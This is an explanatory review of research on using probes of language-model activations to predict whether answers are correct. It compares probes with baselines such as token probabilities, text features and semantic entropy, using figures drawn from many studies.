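A pre-generation probe reads the model's activations after the question and before the first word of the answer. Every answer the model might sample starts from these same activations, so the probe gives them all the same score. It can estimate how often the model will answer a question correctly, but no amount of training will let it distinguish correct sampled answers from incorrect ones.

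Probes that read activations after generation has begun can help distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same task. Miglani and colleagues compared only attempts at the same programming task, so differences in task difficulty could not affect the result. On 448 programs that Qwen2.5-Coder wrote for 56 tasks, their probe read activations averaged over the finished program and had an AUROC of 0.677. A pre-generation probe would score exactly 0.5 on this comparison, because its input is the same for every attempt at a task.

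### Before the first word

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* examines pre-generation probes on seven models, using mathematics problems and programming tasks. The probes read the activations at one of the last few tokens of the prompt. These tokens are part of the chat format and mark where the model's reply begins, but their activations can carry information from the whole question.

For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, the AUROC for greedy answers averaged 0.84 over three test sets. It was 0.837 on MATH (competition problems), 0.762 on GSM8K (school word problems) and 0.911 on the 2025 AIME (a harder competition). The AIME figure deserves little weight because the model got only two of the 30 questions right.

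The study's best-known result concerns GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. From low to high effort, the probe's average AUROC for predicting whether the majority vote of five answers was correct fell from 0.78 to 0.64. On MATH alone, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, and the probe didn't get worse.

| Test set | Questions | AUROC, low effort | AUROC, medium | AUROC, high | Accuracy, low to high |
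|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 | 86.6% to 92.0% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 | 90.0% to 94.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 | 40.0% to 93.3% |
| Average of these three | | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 | |
| AMC | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 | 60.3% to 83.7% |

Most of the fall in the average comes from the AIME. At high effort the model got only two AIME questions wrong, so the AUROC of 0.375 depends entirely on where the probe ranked those two. Much better evidence comes from AMC, a set of school competition problems not included in the average, where the AUROC fell by 0.10 over almost 3,000 questions.

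Results from a nonlinear probe, a small neural network, are only weak evidence that the activations still contain the information in a nonlinear form. The probe's average AUROC of 0.76 at high effort seemed to recover much of the lost performance, but this also comes from the AIME, where its AUROC was 0.858. On MATH and GSM8K, it did worse than the linear probe. When the target was the expected success rate on AMC, its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.11 with the measured rates, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe.

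Simple predictors that never run the model sometimes did as well as the probes. One of them, TF-IDF, represents a question by how often each word appears in it, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. On programming tasks, it had an AUROC of 0.83 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, compared with 0.81 for the probe. For two coding models it came close, with 0.86 and 0.84 against the probe's 0.91 and 0.90. For greedy answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general model, the number of words in the question was a better predictor than the linear probe (0.73 against 0.68). On MATH, the probe was clearly better than TF-IDF, with 0.855 against 0.783 for GPT-OSS-20B at high effort. An AUROC of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to a predictor that uses only the question's text.

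The researchers also used the probes to choose which of five models, or settings of a model, should answer each question. They picked the option with the highest p − λc, where p is the probe's estimate of success, c is the option's usual cost, and λ sets how much cost matters. On MATH, one setting of λ gave 92.1% accuracy for $12.56. Using high effort for every question gave 92.0% for $40.00, so choosing with the probes saved about 70%. Using medium effort for every question, without probes, gave 91.4% for $11.78, so choosing with the probes added 0.7 points of accuracy for $0.78 more.

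### Why longer reasoning is harder to foresee

As with the longer replies in Ashok and May's tests, a reasoning model does much of its work after the point where the probe reads it. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tried to predict which of several candidate answers a model would settle on. On an artificial reasoning task, their probe was right 17.8% of the time at the end of the prompt, no better than chance. Its accuracy was still only 18.2% sixteen tokens before the model stated its conclusion, but rose to 85.7% one token before. They used only runs that ended in the right answer, so the results concern which answer the model will give, not whether it will be right. But they show that a model can reach the right answer nearly every time without the probe finding any trace of that answer in advance.

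Better reasoning also removes the errors that are easiest to predict. Suppose half of a set of questions are easy for a model and half are hard. At low effort, the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right. A predictor that only separates hard questions from easy ones has an AUROC of 0.77. At high effort, the model gets 97% and 87% right, and the AUROC falls to 0.67, even though the predictor separates the questions just as well. A larger share of the remaining errors are unlucky runs on questions that the model usually gets right.

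The AMC results fit this explanation. As GPT-OSS-20B's effort rose, TF-IDF's AUROC fell from 0.692 to 0.625, a drop about two-thirds as large as the probe's. TF-IDF doesn't use activations, so a change in how the model represents questions can't explain its decline.

A mismatch between human and model difficulty may add to the problem. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* also trained probes to predict how hard AMC questions are for students. These probes reached Spearman correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, and GPT-OSS-20B's effort setting made almost no difference. But with more reasoning, the model solved many questions that students find hard, and the correlation between student difficulty and the difficulty that probes predicted for the model fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. Student difficulty, though easier to predict from the activations, thus became a poorer guide to the model's own failures.

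On MATH, high effort cost ten times as much as low effort, so forecasts would save the most money at high effort, where they tend to be least reliable.

### At the first word of the answer

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) predicted correctness from the activation of the first output token, at whichever layer worked best. Their classifier was a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. They studied six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects.

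The classifier's reported accuracy was about 75%. Always guessing the more common outcome, right or wrong, would have been about 63% accurate on average across the same models and datasets. The AUROCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.77, which is no better than many of the pre-generation results. Accuracy can overstate how well a predictor separates right answers from wrong ones. For Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA, the classifier was 78.5% accurate, but always guessing "right" would have been 73.5% accurate because the model was usually right, and the AUROC was only 0.62.

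How much the extra token adds depends on the format. In a multiple-choice exam, the first token may be the letter of the answer, so the probe would be reading the answer itself. In a long solution, it may be a word such as "First", which doesn't contain the answer.

### Partway through the reasoning

Afzal and colleagues tracked how prediction changes as a solution gets longer. They used two models and three sets of mathematics problems, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so guessing would be 50% accurate. For comparison, they trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to make the same prediction from the text alone.

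| Model and problems | BERT, before the solution | Probe, before the solution | Probe, halfway | Probe, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AQuA (algebra) | 53.5% | 60.0% | 60.1% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 76.5% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chinese school exams | 66.2% | 69.1% | 67.2% | 70.9% |
| Mistral 7B, AQuA | 60.1% | 64.7% | 65.1% | 80.2% |
| Mistral 7B, Olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% | 74.2% | 75.9% |
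| Mistral 7B, Chinese school exams | 65.5% | 67.1% | 67.8% | 71.4% |

Access to half a solution improved the predictions surprisingly little. The largest gain came at the end of the solution, for Mistral on AQuA, partly because Mistral often wrote that the question might contain a mistake when its result matched none of the options. BERT could also pick up such remarks, and it reached 71.8% on the finished text.

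A further experiment suggests that the early probes were estimating how hard a problem was for the model. Afzal and colleagues interrupted Llama halfway through 100 solutions from each dataset and told it to answer immediately. Its answer matched the one from the full solution in only 28 to 42 cases per dataset. The interruption itself caused some of the mismatches, since only 57 answers matched even when the model was stopped 99% of the way through Olympiad solutions. Still, if the model usually had no settled answer halfway, the probe could hardly have been checking one.

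David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, found direct evidence for this. A probe that read the first four tokens of the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.84 on a mixture of easy and hard mathematics problems, but 0.77 on the easy problems alone and 0.72 on the hard ones. Part of the score on the mixture therefore came from distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. After 32 tokens, the AUROC rose to 0.84 on the easy problems and 0.76 on the hard ones.

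Solution length may explain some of what remains. David stopped every solution at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 reached that limit. The reported accuracies for Qwen3-8B imply about 620 wrong answers. If most of the solutions that reached the limit had no final answer yet, the probe was largely predicting which ones would reach it.

Other probes are used to stop the reasoning early. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes a small neural network that estimates the probability that each provisional answer in the reasoning is right, using the last layer's activation at the end of the step. If the estimate passes a threshold, the model stops there. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) instead uses a probe that combines activations from many tokens to predict the model's final choice on MMLU questions, and stops the reasoning once one choice is probable enough. On some questions, the probe for the reasoning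 model DeepSeek-R1 gave one choice a very high probability from the first step, while the model was still writing that it was recalling what a term meant.

Han and colleagues tested probes at points where a model was about to name a candidate answer that it would later reject. The probes identified that candidate with 96.6% accuracy, but the eventual answer with only 22.1%, close to chance. A monitor that reads a pharmacy model midway through its reasoning might therefore report "unsafe" only because the model is about to write that word while weighing the options.

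This pattern didn't hold when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with its reasoning mode on. The final answer was easier to predict than the next candidate. The model, task and probe all differed between the two experiments, so the cause is unclear. Many MMLU questions test recall, and a model may determine those answers early. The artificial task requires the model to combine several rules, so its activations contain less information about the final answer until it has done so.

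### After the answer

A probe that reads the model after it has finished answering can use the whole answer. *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) describes LiLaVe, a predictor that reads activations from five layers at each of the last 16 tokens of a solution. It scores each of these 80 activations with boosted decision trees, a series of small trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it, and then averages the scores. For each type of problem, the researchers trained a separate version on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 1,000 questions, each answered at five temperatures.

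They compared LiLaVe with the token probabilities at the end of the solution, the model's rating of its own confidence from 1 to 10, and a verifier. The verifier is a separate language model that other researchers had trained on more than 250,000 examples to judge solutions. All figures are AUROCs.

| Problems | LiLaVe | Token probabilities | Own rating | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
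| GSM-Symbolic (GSM8K with varied details) | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| GSM-Symbolic with two extra clauses | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Linear equations | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| MATH (500 problems) | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

LiLaVe performed about as well as a verifier with 8 billion parameters, using a small fraction of the computation. In a separate test of each position, activations from the first few tokens predicted correctness better than chance, but those near the end usually did better. The choice of layer made little difference.

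A predictor trained on answers sampled at temperature 0 had an AUROC on GSM8K of 0.742 when tested on answers at temperature 0, and 0.872 when tested on answers at temperature 1.1. Piotrowski and colleagues suggest that errors are easier to spot at high temperatures. An auditor should therefore test a predictor at the deployed model's temperature, since a test on more random answers could make it look much better than it is.

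A predictor can also read the model after it has answered. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), the model receives a programming task and the program it wrote, and must reply with a single Yes or No to whether the program is correct. The same pass provides the probabilities of Yes and No and the activations for a probe. This requires one more pass over the task and the program, but nobody has to run the code.

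Reading the activations after the model has answered can't save the computation used for the first answer, but it can be used to decide whether a second attempt is worthwhile. When Piotrowski and colleagues asked Llama to correct all of its solutions, accuracy fell by 15 to 30 percentage points, because the model changed many right answers to wrong ones. When they asked it to correct only solutions with low LiLaVe scores, accuracy rose clearly on two of the four datasets and slightly on the other two. The best threshold ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, so a user would have to tune it for each kind of problem.

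## What activations add to the visible answer and the token probabilities

A common claim about language models is that they know more than they show. The argument for it is short:

1. A probe on the model's activations can tell which answer to a question is right.
2. The model gives a wrong answer to that question.
3. The model therefore contains knowledge that its output does not express.

If this is true, an auditor who sees only outputs will miss errors that the activations could reveal. But the argument has gaps. A verdict missing from the written answer may still be present in the token probabilities. The probe may be using clues visible in the text, such as the length of the answer. Or it may have learned the task from its labelled examples, using activations that do little more than record the question.

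### The evidence for hidden knowledge

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that probes work much better on some tokens than on others. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the token that matters is the last one in "Hartford". They compared probes at the end of the answer and at the end of the sentence with two signals from the output, the best of several summaries of the output scores and the model's self-assessment. Self-assessment is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. All figures are AUROCs.

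| Model and task | Output scores | Self-assessment | Probe, end of reply | Probe, exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, common sense (WinoBias) | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, common sense (WinoBias) | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
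| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The probe applied at the exact answer did better than the output scores in every case, though by only 0.04 for Llama on trivia. The probe applied at the end of the reply sometimes did worse than the output scores.

Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This made Mistral more accurate on all three tasks. Some of the largest gains, of 30 to 40 percentage points, came on trivia questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. However, the probes rarely did better than the output scores on datasets they had not been trained on.

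Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tried to measure how much knowledge is hidden. For each question, they paired every right candidate answer with every wrong one and computed K, the share of pairs in which the right answer got the higher score. K is like an AUROC computed within one question, so a probe can't raise it just by telling easy questions from hard ones.

Researchers asked three models about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the reference answer if it was missing, and had another language model grade the candidates. They then scored the candidates in four ways. Three used only the model's output: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the model's own assessment of the answer. The fourth used a linear probe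 on the model's activations, trained on other questions.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus (B58 is also the name of a BMW engine). Pairing each of the two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B's probability of writing each answer ranked the right one higher in three pairs, its self-assessment did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight. K, the share of pairs ranked correctly, was therefore 0.625 for self-assessment and 1 for the probe, a relative gap of 60%.

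Averaged over all models and question types, the relative gap between the probe and the best output score was 40%. A rise in K from 0.5 to 0.7 is a gap of this size, so the figure doesn't mean that 40% of the models' knowledge was hidden. The average gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. Self-assessment was the best output score in every case.

For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among sampled answers can't recover an answer that was never sampled. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, while choosing the one with the highest token probability gave 22.3%. The probe reached 32.0% when the reference answer was always included among the candidates, but this isn't possible in practice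 when the reference answer is unknown.

A threshold can be badly placed even when the ranking is perfect. In the Volvo example, the probe gave its top candidate only a 0.465 probability of being right, so a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected all six candidates.

### A model that always answered YES

Villuri and colleagues found the same problem in the output of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters. They gave it lists of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed, and the other half were versions of these made false by a single change in meaning, usually a negation. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

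A probe on the activations from layer 18 had an AUROC of 0.96, even on types of argument that were not in its training data. This looks like a perfect case of hidden knowledge. But Villuri and colleagues also looked at the model's margin:

m = score(YES) − score(NO) = u·h

Here h is the activation from which the model computes its output scores, u is the model's weights for the token YES minus its weights for NO, and m = u·h. If the model has to choose between the two words and always takes the higher score, it writes YES when m is above zero. The calculation is the same as a linear probe's w·h + b, except that the weights were fixed by the model's own training and the bias is zero.

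The margin alone, which requires no probe or labelled examples, had an AUROC of 0.89. True conclusions usually had higher margins than false ones, but all 1,200 margins were above zero. Six invented trials show how margins can all be positive and still usually be higher for true conclusions.

| Does the conclusion follow? | Margin | Answer with threshold 0 | Answer with threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
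| Yes | 4.6 | YES | YES |
| Yes | 4.2 | YES | YES |
| Yes | 3.4 | YES | YES |
| No | 3.6 | YES, wrong | YES, wrong |
| No | 2.8 | YES, wrong | NO |
| No | 2.4 | YES, wrong | NO |

Eight of the nine pairs of a true and a false conclusion are in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.89. Yet accuracy is only 50% with a threshold of zero, compared with 83% with a threshold of 3. The threshold offset measures this problem by dividing the average margin by the standard deviation of the margins. Here it is 3.5/0.755, or about 4.6, the same as Villuri and colleagues measured for Qwen3-0.6B.

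To repair the real model, they fitted one threshold on 29 of their 30 types of argument and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every type. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin, which needs no labels, worked equally well, but only because half of the conclusions were true. If 90% of the drug pairs a pharmacist asks about are safe, a median threshold will still classify half of all the pairs as unsafe.

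Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. It moved the average margin almost to zero, mostly kept the order of the trials, and raised accuracy to 81.4%. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%. No threshold on the original margins could reach that accuracy, so the reasoning probably added computation instead of just correcting the offset.

The right threshold depends on the wording of the prompt. Villuri and colleagues varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options for five models. Across 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the size of the offset grew, with a Spearman correlation of −0.93. A threshold from one phrasing gave 77% to 83% accuracy on another phrasing with a similar offset, but 63% to 75% when the offsets differed by two standard deviations. An auditor would therefore have to set the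 threshold again after every change to the prompt.

### Three diagnoses and their remedies

Comparing the probe with the margin can show why a model's answers are uninformative. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three causes.

| Diagnosis | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | High | High | Move the threshold, or add worked examples |
| Verdict present but not read out | Near 0.5 | High | Use the activations, or change the model |
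| Nothing computed | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Neither a threshold nor a probe will help |

Both problems can occur together. For Qwen3-0.6B on the logic task, the wrong threshold was the main problem, but the probe scored 0.076 higher than the margin, so the output scores had also lost some information about the verdict.

A second task produced the other two patterns. An ant follows a series of moves on a grid, and the model must judge whether a statement about its final position is true. The false positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so the statement alone could not reveal whether it was true. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.54 and the probe's was 0.58, so there was little to recover. For two or three moves, they were 0.59 and 0.70, which suggests that the model had computed part of the answer but that much of it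 never reached the output scores.

An auditor who reaches the last diagnosis needs a different way to answer the question, such as longer reasoning, a better model or a human expert. This diagnosis is also the hardest to establish, because a low score shows only that a linear probe found nothing in the activations it was given.

Arbitrary answer labels caused a failure that fits none of the three. When Qwen3-4B had to write "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 when the options were in one order. The ranking was almost perfectly reversed, so changing the threshold would not fix it.

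*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) adds evidence that a model's activations can contain a correct answer that the model doesn't give. It describes one set of directions in the residual stream that indicates which option is probably correct, and another that indicates which option the model will choose. Across eight benchmarks, the gap between the model's knowledge and its answers was larger when the two sets agreed less. Steering the model to align them improved its accuracy. Villuri and colleagues ask how much of such a gap remains after a correction that doesn't use activations.

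### Larger models and a conflict with earlier results

On the logic task, the probe's advantage almost disappeared in larger models.

| Measurement | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when choosing only between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
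| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead over the margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin avoids this problem too. The probe's lead at 8B is small, and its 95% confidence interval starts just above zero.

A probe with a small lead in AUROC can still be right on many of the trials the model gets wrong. The 4B model got 82 trials wrong, and a probe gave the right verdict on 52 of them (63.4%). But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, only 1.8 points above the model's, so replacing the model's answers with the probe's would fix 52 errors and introduce about 30 new ones.

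The probe also detected whether conclusions were plausible in themselves, as well as whether they followed from their premises. A probe on Qwen3-0.6B still had an AUROC of 0.82 with the premises removed from the prompt, because many false conclusions were implausible. The best evidence that the model used the premises comes from false conclusions that swapped who did what to whom, for which including the premises raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.92.

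Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what others call hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. That holds for their logic task, but a wrong threshold can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because their measure K depends only on how a method ranks the answers to one question, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. Self-assessment, which measures how strongly the model favours "True" for each candidate, is also close to a margin, and the probe on Gemma beat it by 57%.

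The two studies differ in ways that could account for this. One tested logic, where the prompt contains everything needed for the answer, and the other tested recall of obscure facts. Gekhman and colleagues also compared a probe trained on labelled answers with output scores that used no labels, so some of the gap may come from the labels. A classifier trained on several output signals would be a fairer comparison.

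Villuri and colleagues studied only synthetic tasks in English and models with at most 8 billion parameters, and they did not test whether changing the activations would move the threshold. Results may differ for natural questions with less certain labels, since probes have beaten output-based signals on financial reports, and there was a wide gap between probe and output in a clinical triage test.

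### Clues in the visible text

A model that judges a given conclusion writes only one word, but when it writes a longer answer, the text can show whether the answer is wrong. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions and tried to predict which were correct from either activations or ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and whether it was complete.

For Qwen3-4B, the ten features had an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading and 0.970 under lenient grading, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the best results from activations. Combining the two added nothing. These models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot without a probe. Larger models make fewer mistakes of this kind, so the ten features would probably be less useful for them.

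Careless grading also created a false signal. Villuri and colleagues first marked a conclusion as correct if it shared enough keywords with the reference. By this measure, 15.7% of conclusions were correct, but under strict grading by two language models only 5.5% were. Keyword overlap depends partly on an answer's length and wording, both of which activations encode. A probe can therefore predict the keyword label without detecting whether the conclusion is correct. Testing on new types of argument didn't expose this, because the faulty labels had the same bias there.

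Benchmarks can contain the same kind of flaw. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six sets of questions that researchers use to test error detectors. In four of them, the prompt contained both a correct and a wrong answer. A score based only on the wording of the two answers, without any model, had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval (a general set), 0.89 on legal questions and 0.71 on medical ones. A probe with a similar score on these sets may have detected only the wording.

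They then ran 22 detection methods on the two datasets where the model wrote its answer freely. On HaluBench, which covers several subjects, two probes trained on labelled answers, including Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 classifier, reached an AUROC of about 0.91. Methods that needed no labels were close to chance. On RAGTruth, where a model answers from documents and experts check the result, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. That is discouraging for banks and courts, which mostly want models to work from documents.

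The length of an answer can work about as well as some elaborate detectors. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), length alone had an average AUROC of 0.67 for a Llama model on three question-answering sets. A detector called eRank scored 0.68, and perplexity, a simple summary of the token probabilities, scored 0.78.

### Control tasks

A probe might also learn to do the task itself instead of detecting what the language model has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. Their example was a probe that labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be labelled an adverb. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can do well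 only by recognising words and memorising the label for each.

They call the difference between accuracy on the real task and on the control task selectivity.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network was 0.1 points better than the linear probe at the real task, but it could also learn random labels almost as well as the real ones, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about what the activations contain. Even the linear probe memorised many of the random labels, so using a simple probe isn't a sufficient safeguard without the random-label control.

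Correctness probes need a different control. If every test question is new, a probe trained on random labels will score 0.5 whatever its capacity, because the training labels can't help it predict the test labels. The random labels have to belong to something that appears in both sets. To check a pharmacy model, an auditor could give each drug a random label and train a probe to predict it from questions about that drug. If the probe succeeds on new questions about the same drugs, a correctness probe's score on the real labels may come from memorising which drugs the model tends to get wrong.

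*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether probes detect more than an activation's position in the model's reasoning, since early positions lead to success more often than later ones. One control gives all activations from a position the same random label, to measure how much a probe could gain from position alone. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on the shuffled labels by an average AUROC of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

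### The baselines a probe should beat

Control tasks only test what a probe can learn by itself. Testing whether the auditor could get the same warning without activations requires baselines, which are predictors with less access to the model.

The text and the model's weights determine every activation, so someone with both could in principle recompute them all. A probe is worth having only if it detects something that simpler predictors miss, and each way it might fail to do so suggests a baseline to test it against.

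| Baseline | What it tests for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length and form | Wrong answers that look different | Ten text features beat the probes of Villuri and colleagues by 0.13 |
| Question difficulty | Hard questions that any reader could identify | Four simple measures beat their pre-generation probes |
| A separate text encoder | Meaning that another model can extract from the text | An encoder scored 0.64 on their logic task, far below the probe's 0.96 |
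| Token probabilities | A verdict that reached the output | The margin came within 0.008 of the probe at 8B |
| The model's self-assessment | Errors the model can identify when asked | This was the best output score for Gekhman and colleagues |

A probe may outperform a text-based predictor partly because that predictor is weak. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning had an AUROC of 0.758 where those tokens stated no answer. TF-IDF, which only counts words, scored 0.641 on the same text. But across questions, the probe did not beat every text-based predictor, and a fine-tuned language model predicted better from the text than TF-IDF did.

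Another language model is an even harder baseline to beat. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or those of a different model given the same question. On full test sets of trivia and mathematics, the other model's activations generally worked about as well. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result for models of about 70 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's correctness better than Llama3-70B did.

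This could mean that a model's activations hold no special information about its own errors, or it may happen because models tend to fail on the same questions. The three models in Ashuach and colleagues' main experiments agreed on whether they were right or wrong about 75% to 80% of the time. On questions where two models differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. A bank or hospital that can't get a commercial model's activations could therefore try a probe on an open model that reads the same questions, though its predictions would suffer most on facts that only one of the models has learned.

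A probe should improve on all the baselines combined, because several weak signals can be strong together. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the question, the answer's form and wording, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers in one predictor. They then measured how much adding a probe's score raised the predictor's AUROC. One task was to name the official identifier of a cyberattack technique or software weakness, and an invented identifier counted as an error. The other was a multiple-choice test on cybersecurity.

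| Model and task | Combined baseline | Probe alone | Both | Gain from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The probe appeared to perform best on the identifiers, but it was least needed there. The baseline, a text classifier, had an unusual advantage on that task because the same identifiers could appear in both the training and test data, so it could memorise which ones were invented. On multiple choice, the activations gave a real but modest improvement.

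The gain also depended on how good the baseline was. For Llama on multiple choice, the gain was 0.060 when the baseline included only the text of the chosen option, and 0.039 when it also included the model's full response. Li and colleagues also tested both predictors without the token probabilities and the agreement between answers. The gain from activations grew, but the combined predictor became worse at finding errors.

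## Confident errors, tested on financial reports

Token probabilities and repeated answers are least helpful for detecting errors that a model makes every time. An analyst who asks a question again and gets the same figure will probably trust it more, even if it is wrong. Activations could therefore be most useful for detecting these confident errors, if they contain any information about them.

### One question answered eight times

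Suppose a company's revenue rose from $200 million to $224 million, and an analyst asks a model for the percentage growth. The right answer is 12%, but a model that divides the increase by the later year's revenue instead of the earlier year's will answer 10.7%. The analyst asks eight times, and the model answers 10.7% every time, with a stated confidence of 95%.

The model's accuracy on this question is 0 out of 8, and its output consistency is 8 out of 8. Its confidence is an estimate of the chance that the answer is right, such as the stated 95% or the answer's token probability. Many researchers also measure confidence by output consistency, although a model can repeat a wrong answer as reliably as a right one.

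Calibration can only be measured over a set of questions. If a model gives 95% confidence for each of 100 answers and 95 are right, it is perfectly calibrated on those questions. The other five are still high-confidence errors, and the confidence figure can't be used to identify them because it is the same for all 100 answers.

### Why asking again doesn't help

The best-known resampling method is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested on 30 combinations of models and tasks. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. In its simplest form, the score is:

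H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Here p_c is the share of answers in group c, and the sum runs over all the groups. The score is zero when every answer means the same thing, and rises as the answers spread out. For the revenue question, three possible sets of eight answers give these scores:

| Eight answers | Accuracy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 12% four times, 10.7% four times | 4/8 | 0.69 |
| 12% eight times | 8/8 | 0 |
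| 10.7% eight times | 0/8 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same score because the formula uses only the sizes of the groups, not which group is right. Taking more samples or using any other measure of agreement wouldn't change this.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect errors that vary from run to run. In one of their examples, a model sometimes names the right target for the drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar but wrong one. In their tests, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.687 for a logistic regression probe on the model's final activation. They acknowledged that the method does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

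*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains linear probes to predict from activations whether semantic entropy will be high or low, which avoids repeated sampling when the probes are used. These labels have the same weakness as the original method, because a confident error and a confident right answer are both labelled "low". Even a probe that learned the labels perfectly could not tell them apart, so a probe meant to detect confident errors has to be trained on correctness labels instead.

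Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much worse detectors perform on repeated errors. They counted an error as repeated if 15 sampled answers all meant the same as the model's greedy answer. For each model and subject, they built two test sets, one containing right answers and repeated errors, the other right answers and varying errors. The ranges below cover four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions.

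| Detector | AUROC, repeated errors | AUROC, varying errors |
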